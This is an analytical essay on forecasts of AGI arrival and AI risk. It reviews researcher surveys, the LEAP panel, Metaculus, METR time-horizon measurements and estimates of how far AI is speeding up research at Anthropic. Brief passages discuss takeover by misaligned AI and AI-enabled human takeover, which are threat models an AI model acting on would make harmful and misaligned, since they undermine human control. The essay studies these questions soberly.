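Critics have also questioned whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. If many sceptics did the same, the median is too high.

Only 15% of the people invited responded, so those who replied may have been more worried about AI risk than those who didn't. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but they make up only about one in thirteen of everyone invited. Trusting the result therefore requires indirect evidence about the people who didn't reply, and AI Impacts has a fair amount of it. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page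 of questions, and 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. AI Impacts also paid respondents, to give people with no special interest in the subject a reason to reply.

The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. Some of the remaining bias lowers the survey's risk estimates and delays its HLMI forecasts, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher risks and expected HLMI sooner. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that refusals like Dietterich's might account for a tenth of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks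 the true share is lower.

A larger survey seems at first to contradict these findings. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about a wide range of issues. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most of the researchers are not focused on existential threats.

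Both results can be true, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation or surveillance, which are already here. In the Expert Survey, too, more than half of respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. Questions about worries measure what is on people's minds, but a funder calculating expected harm needs a probability, even a rough one. AI Impacts also points out that the survey led by O'Donovan had a response rate of only 4% and appears to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

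### Whether to slow down

Researchers' opinions about how fast AI should be developed may be changing. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. In a survey by O'Donovan's team in the summer of 2024, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

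The rise from four in ten to more than half comes from separate surveys with different questions, and the difference between the results for tasks and occupations shows how much the question alone can change the answers. If the same sort of people had answered both times, the rise would be a large shift, because wanting a slowdown is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed. Support among researchers also does not show how likely a slowdown is, since companies and governments would have to carry it out.

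### The safety leaders

People who work on existential risk give much earlier dates and much higher risks. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median date was 2030 for a 25% chance of AGI and 2033 for a 50% chance. The middle half of the 50% dates ranged only from 2031 to 2036. These answers came before forecasters shortened their timelines in the autumn.

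The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, more cheaply and better than human workers. That is close to the Expert Survey's wording for occupations, so the survey's 2116 date for occupations is a fairer comparison than its 2047 date. The organisers' definition leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs, which must account for some of the difference. Several attendees said the physical jobs still included made their forecasts later, in one case by one to three years.

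The attendees gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, and at least one attendee was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought a permanent loss of power quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad.

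Selection bias is a much bigger problem here than in the Expert Survey. Someone who thinks that AGI is a century away, or that it will be harmless, has little reason to build a career in AI safety and won't be invited. One critic of the survey estimated that the invited group represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another said that the field also includes academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause and other groups with different views, and that the strongest critics of the consensus matter more than the average guest. An attendee replied that about half of the groups on that critic's list were decently represented.

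The survey was also criticised as circular. The organisers had circulated memos by prominent people, some of which called for more work on "AI-enabled human takeover", in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Attendees then named this as the risk that most needed extra resources, and 43 of the 59 wanted more. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos.

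On average, the attendees leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend. This lean came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. It may not mean much, because the question didn't specify whether total spending was fixed, and anyone who assumed a growing budget could ask for more of everything without the cuts a fixed budget would require. Attendees also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more money or effort. Advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

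The attendees broadly agreed in their memos that AI safety is limited by a shortage of talent rather than funding. If they are right, more money will do little unless it recruits or trains people who would otherwise do something else. Even then, the benefit may go to AI companies. One attendee wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for them.

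## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

A forecasting panel questions the same people month after month. The organisers ask for numerical forecasts with written reasons, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Prediction platforms work in a similar way, except that anyone can join. By contrast, most people who answer a one-off survey never learn how accurate their answers were. If the survey is repeated, it mostly goes to other people, so a new result may come from new respondents rather than changed minds.

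Scoring encourages people to report what they really believe, provided the scoring rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The penalty is the squared distance between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

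Organisers also write a resolution rule for each question in advance, to determine whether the event happened. These rules can be strict. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

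AGI is poorly suited to this kind of forecasting because there is no agreed test for it, and someone who predicts it will arrive in 2050 may wait decades to find out how accurate they were.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. A sample of the public and a group of superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

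In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. For many questions, panelists gave a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so Murphy and colleagues could separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. The two contributed almost equally to the total spread. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts.

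In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, judged by the standards of 2025. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote in the announcement paraphrases this as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar.)

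According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Newspapers will be tempted to print 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI as likely as not. But it assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the experts gave a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption:

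| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the implied date is about 2057.

This calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 30% and 60%. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 25%, 24% and 54%, with a median of 25%. We can't tell how far off 2057 is without the individual answers.

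The eighth wave also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, while the public's average barely changed. These are modest shifts for nine months, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

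Levels 9 and 10 correspond roughly to transformative AI, and experts on average gave them a combined 35% chance by 2040. That is well above the 20% implied for AGI by 2039. Panelists may think AI could transform society without passing the AGI test, for instance by automating most but not all office work. Some of the difference may also arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians.

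The Forecasting Research Institute has since published two more survey waves, one on AI's risks and one on its benefits. The later wave, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, closed on 7 July 2026. In both, respondents were asked what would follow if AI progress were slow or rapid. Neither report gives a new date for AGI.

### Letting the panel decide

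There is no agreed test for AGI, so LEAP counts it as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it has. The 2050 date is therefore a forecast of when most panelists will agree, which could be some time after the technology arrives if they keep raising their standards.

An earlier question of this kind led to a reporting error. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the error, and titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the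 LEAP survey*. In November 2025 the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid.

The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of votes they expect it to get. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 26%, which is the best answer under the squared-error rule that LEAP uses. If the penalty were the plain distance from the outcome, the best answer would be 10%, even though the expert's beliefs about AI would be the same.

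Few panelists probably reasoned this way in the middle of a long survey. The question filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted he had misread it. The correction fixed the report, but nobody can tell which question each respondent had in mind.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored. Karger also argued that a stubborn forecaster can still be good at predicting what colleagues will say. titotal replied that an answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking for the expert's own probability first and adding a question that can be scored. This would take panelists a little more time and remove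 most of the ambiguity.

Bouchard raised a separate objection that the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less progress had no option to say so, and this ambitious starting point may have raised their other answers.

The AGI question in the eighth wave is better designed because panelists gave a probability, but their answers still reflect their beliefs about the panel as well as about AI.

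### Metaculus

Metaculus instead defines AGI by a checklist. Its main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), dates from August 2020 and requires a single system to pass four tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the rules. In the first test, judges question the system for two hours by text, image and audio and try to tell it from a human. The system must also control a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and pass a programming test.

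A checklist leaves less to opinion, but it may miss what people care about. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of prediction sites, describes a question on the prediction market Manifold that requires only that AI "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It calls this more subjective than the Metaculus rules but closer to an actual definition of AGI.

AI Impacts explains that Metaculus is not a market. Forecasters compete for reputation, and the site combines their answers into a "community prediction" that gives some people's forecasts more weight than others'. That prediction has moved a great deal for general AI:

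| When | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away | |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | |

The latest median on Metaculus, from about 1,900 forecasters, is 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in early 2025. In between, the median rose by more than three years and then fell back. These swings stayed within the range forecasters gave in early 2025, so they don't discredit the method, but they are a good reason not to plan around a particular year.

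Metaculus has a second question about "weakly general" AI, which Anthony (2020) wrote with conditions that are easier to meet. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median forecast had dropped by about 25 years since early 2020, to January 2026. The median has since moved later, to December 2026 in late 2024, May 2027 in July 2025 and September 2027 in mid-2026.

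In mid-2026 forecasters also gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI at the time. This odd order may arise partly because medians don't add exactly and only 357 people had answered the question about the gap. The robot test probably matters too, because a superintelligence that nobody had connected to a robot arm would fail Barnett's checklist for general AI.

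Scoring can do little to improve forecasts about the distant future. The AGI question may stay open until 2199, so most of a forecaster's reputation comes from questions about the next few months. 80,000 Hours points out that skill at those questions may not carry over to radically new events. The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds.

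Forecasters have even less incentive to be accurate about catastrophes. AI Impacts notes that a prediction market can't reward a correct forecast of an event that prevents the payout, and that forecasters who die can't benefit from a better reputation. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, but anyone who said 0% would face no penalty for being wrong.

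### Why the dates are decades apart

Forecasts from LEAP's experts imply a 50% date of around 2057, about thirty years later than the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts for a SAR and TED-AI.

Some of this gap comes from differences between the milestones. A SAR only has to be good at AI research, whereas LEAP's AGI has to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. But the milestones don't explain the gap for TED-AI, which is about as broad as LEAP's AGI and has to meet a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts give their AGI only a 20% chance by 2039.

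LEAP's cost condition probably adds a few years at most. If the first system with the required abilities cost 100 times as much as a human worker, its price would have to fall twentyfold. That would take a little over two years if prices halved every six months. The requirement that the system be commercially available could add more time, since a company might keep its best AI for its own use.

The choice of forecasters seems to matter more. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 under the same definition, according to 80,000 Hours. Eighteen years is a large gap between two groups with excellent records. The choice of forecasters doesn't explain all of it, because ChatGPT was released between the two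 forecasts and Samotsvety had shortened its timelines since 2022.

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to forecast it on Metaculus or join the AI Futures Project, but they may also know more about AGI. LEAP avoids some of this self-selection by inviting people from many fields, though this means including experts who seldom think about AGI.

LEAP's panelists answered in the spring, before the evidence of faster progress at Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. A new survey would probably give earlier dates, but recent updates offer little reason to expect the gap to close. The Metaculus median moved only seven months earlier between mid-2026 and late 2026, even though the question's page listed the AI Futures Project's November post. But the same median moved about forty years earlier between 2020 and early 2025, so much larger revisions are possible.

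The remaining disagreement looks real and concerns the years after AI masters software. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and AGI about twenty years after that. The software forecast already looks too slow, since one model had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed. The AI Futures Project expects AGI perhaps a year or two after AI masters software, because it expects an intelligence explosion. If the experts are right that most other work is much harder to automate than software, faster progress in coding brings their AGI date forward only a little.

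## Measurements of AI systems and of the speed of AI research

People can roughly measure how close AI is to mastering software. Most of the measurements come from METR, whose findings led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. METR tests the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and in 2026 it also studied how fast one company's systems were improving.

### Time horizons

Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret. A model that goes from 60% to 80% on an exam has improved, but you can't tell from the scores how much more work it can do. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers record how long human experts take to complete tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours, then estimate an AI model's chance of success on tasks of each length. The model's time horizon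 is the length at which that chance falls to a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *β* of 0.5, the curve gives:

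| Time a skilled human needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 33% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour, a sixteenth of its 50% horizon. Real gaps can be nearly as large. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. These hours measure how long tasks take humans, not how long the model works unattended. The model may finish a 12-hour task in far less time, or fail.

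Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, compared with less than fourfold a year between 2019 and 2025. At the current pace, a sixteenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about fourteen months of progress. The best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

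The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the early ones. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, the results give a lower bound on its horizon but hardly any upper bound. In March, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long they would take a human instead of timing someone. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of twelve, or about thirteen months of progress at the current doubling rate.

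Longer tasks help, but timing a skilled person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days, and METR needs many such tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat, on coding and optimisation, the skilled humans METR tested. Human working time becomes a poor measure when the humans do worse than the model.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Another difficulty is that time horizons cover tasks a computer can mark. AI companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, so the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train on. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not be as widespread in other areas.

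METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last. But designing evaluations is METR's own job, and this failure is more informative than another success on a coding test.

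Results from inside OpenAI also suggest that the tests are tidier than real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. If those are hours of skilled human work, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research is at most a few hours, far below 27 hours. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Performance also varies widely by task. The agents do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

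None of these tests covers medicine, law, management or laboratory science, so anyone who expects AI to automate office work soon after it automates software development needs some other reason to think so.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

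In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR's estimates of how much faster scores have risen since October 2025 depend on the analysis:

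| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Every version shows some acceleration, but few people would worry about a factor of 1.1. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case including those models is misleading. METR also notes that models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

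Outsiders can't reproduce the main estimate because it includes unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone are compatible with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation is hard to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025 and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

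Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

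METR disclosed that a member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could cost METR future access to companies. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which is some reason to think it wasn't looking for a dramatic result.

It matters whether the true figure is above or below 2, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the speed of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.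 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The best outside estimate runs from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range for a company to apply a threshold of 2 very precisely.

### How much faster researchers work

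If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the speed at which researchers work. The factor by which AI assistance speeds up a given kind of work is called uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift as fourfold if the company would be equally happy to keep using AI or to give it up entirely and have its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

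Cotra worked out how much uplift METR's result requires. Suppose that better algorithms account for a share *a* of the growth in capabilities, and training compute for the rest. If training compute stays on its old trend, doubling overall growth means that algorithms must improve

$$1+\frac{1}{a}$$

times as fast. That is three times if *a* is one half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. In her model of research, which weights labour and experiments equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for the easier ideas running out raises her rough answer to tenfold.

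Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12. Tadepalli points out that this number comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which people chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. The number seems to confirm the calculation, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised a more formal survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options.

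People are also poor judges of their own speed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, writes that open-source developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of these developers had little experience with AI tools, unlike Anthropic's staff.

Tadepalli tests the self-reports by asking what else a company would give up to keep its AI. He assumes a sevenfold uplift, a figure he had earlier used in a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments, than its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. He reviewed METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, a fivefold speed-up, but that was a burst of work that wasn't typical of his job. He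 also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages large answers, since someone who says "12 times as productive" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, contains answers to a question close to the one Tadepalli wanted. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. Losing 30% of the compute therefore slows research as much as reducing everyone's working speed by a factor of (1/0.7)<sup>0.45/0.55</sup>, or about 1.3. The answer about staff gives nearly the same factor if doubling the number of people is equivalent to only a 1.4-fold increase in everyone's speed, as Tadepalli's other figures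 imply.

The 1.3 and the 7 measure different things, however. OpenAI's researchers compared the best current AI with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding assistant, so their answers leave out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself. If GPT-5.2 had doubled their speed, the full uplift would be about 2.6. The survey is good evidence that recent models haven't made OpenAI's researchers several times faster than they were with GPT-5.2, but it doesn't show that the total uplift at Anthropic, a different company, is 1.3.

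Kwa estimated the uplift from AI using the amount of code people produce. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If researchers once spent half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

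Kwa found that uplift is between 2.7 and 3.1 regardless of how easily code can replace other research work. If code and other work depend heavily on each other, researchers shift their time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. If code can easily replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and the speed-up per hour is only about fourfold. The quality of the code matters more. If AI's code is nearly twice as long as a human's for the same job, uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's best guess in July was an uplift of 2.5 from coding tools alone.

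This seems the most reliable estimate because it starts from something Anthropic counted. It is also well below the tenfold uplift in Cotra's calculation. Newer models and help with work other than coding could explain part of the difference.

### Whether compute explains the speed-up

Tadepalli thinks a growing supply of experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas, explains much of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, having twice as much experimental compute as the trend predicts would raise overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI gave no extra help.

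In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument goes further: a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiments. Write *L* for research labour, *K* for AI uplift and *C* for experimental compute. Then

$$\text{pace of software progress}\propto (KL)^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

and the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to (*KL*/*C*)<sup>0.55</sup>. If compute costs the same per unit however much the company uses, it should increase *C* in proportion to *K*. The pace then rises by *K*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup>, which is just *K*.

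Most of the conflict between the estimates would disappear if Anthropic's experimental compute had grown along with productivity. On Cotra's figures, doubling overall progress requires software to improve up to three times as fast. Greenblatt's exponents imply that a threefold increase would require a productivity uplift of about 7 if experimental compute stayed on its old trend, but only 3 if compute grew along with productivity. An uplift of 3 is not far above Kwa's estimate. But Anthropic would have needed about three times as much experimental compute as its trend predicted, and it has not published figures that would let outsiders check whether it had that much.

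Tadepalli uses the two exponents to split the credit, giving AI 55% of whatever AI and compute together explain and compute 45%. METR's 80% therefore becomes 44% for AI and 36% for compute, with 20% unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes interviews that are consistent with this split. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks.

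The weakest assumption, as Tadepalli admits, is that the price of compute stays constant. Extra chips are scarce, and chips that run experiments can't serve customers or train the next model. If the price rises steeply as Anthropic uses more compute, the company will expand its experiments less, and AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal price rises about 2.5-fold each time compute doubles.

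Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, neither contribution would have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli accepts that METR may have meant this. The distinction still matters for future progress, because a company can move computing power from other uses into research only until there is none left to move, and then it depends on the supply of new chips. Limiting research compute would also slow progress more if compute accounts for much of that progress, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for regulating compute.

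METR, Cotra and Greenblatt had addressed parts of this before Tadepalli's objections appeared. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli thinks experimental compute was no bottleneck because Anthropic could buy more of it. Cotra had called her tenfold figure very uncertain, and her calculation assumed that compute stayed on trend. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model to argue against the high estimates. Greenblatt had called even a fourfold uplift very unlikely when Anthropic's staff reported one earlier in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

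Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on public benchmarks, although its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. He takes this as a sign that AI uplift isn't yet decisive. The evidence is fairly weak, because a company can catch up by using more compute or copying ideas, and he thinks DeepMind's unreleased models are probably still behind.

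Progress has been faster even if AI contributed little to it. In *Updates from METR report*, written ten days before Tadepalli's first objections, Davidson (2026) argues that some of the recent speed-up came from research getting easier, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work well. If AI added little labour, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would also strengthen the feedback loop once AI can do the research. Davidson moved strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, because a shortage of compute could still hold research back later.

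## Models that turn trends into arrival dates

To turn METR's measurements of present and recent AI into an arrival date, a forecaster has to choose a trend to extend, decide where on it the milestone lies, and account for AI's growing help with the research that drives the trend. The AI Futures Project released the most detailed model of this kind, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Less than a year later, AI seemed to be speeding up research far more than the model had predicted.

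### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates the leading AI company. The company's researchers, with help from AI, use computing power to test ideas, and the ideas that work lead to better algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs both raise effective compute, which makes the AI more capable. The AI then does more of the research.

Before an Automated Coder arrives, AI helps mainly by writing code. Researchers can set up experiments faster, but they have limited computing power to run them, so each further gain in coding speed helps less.

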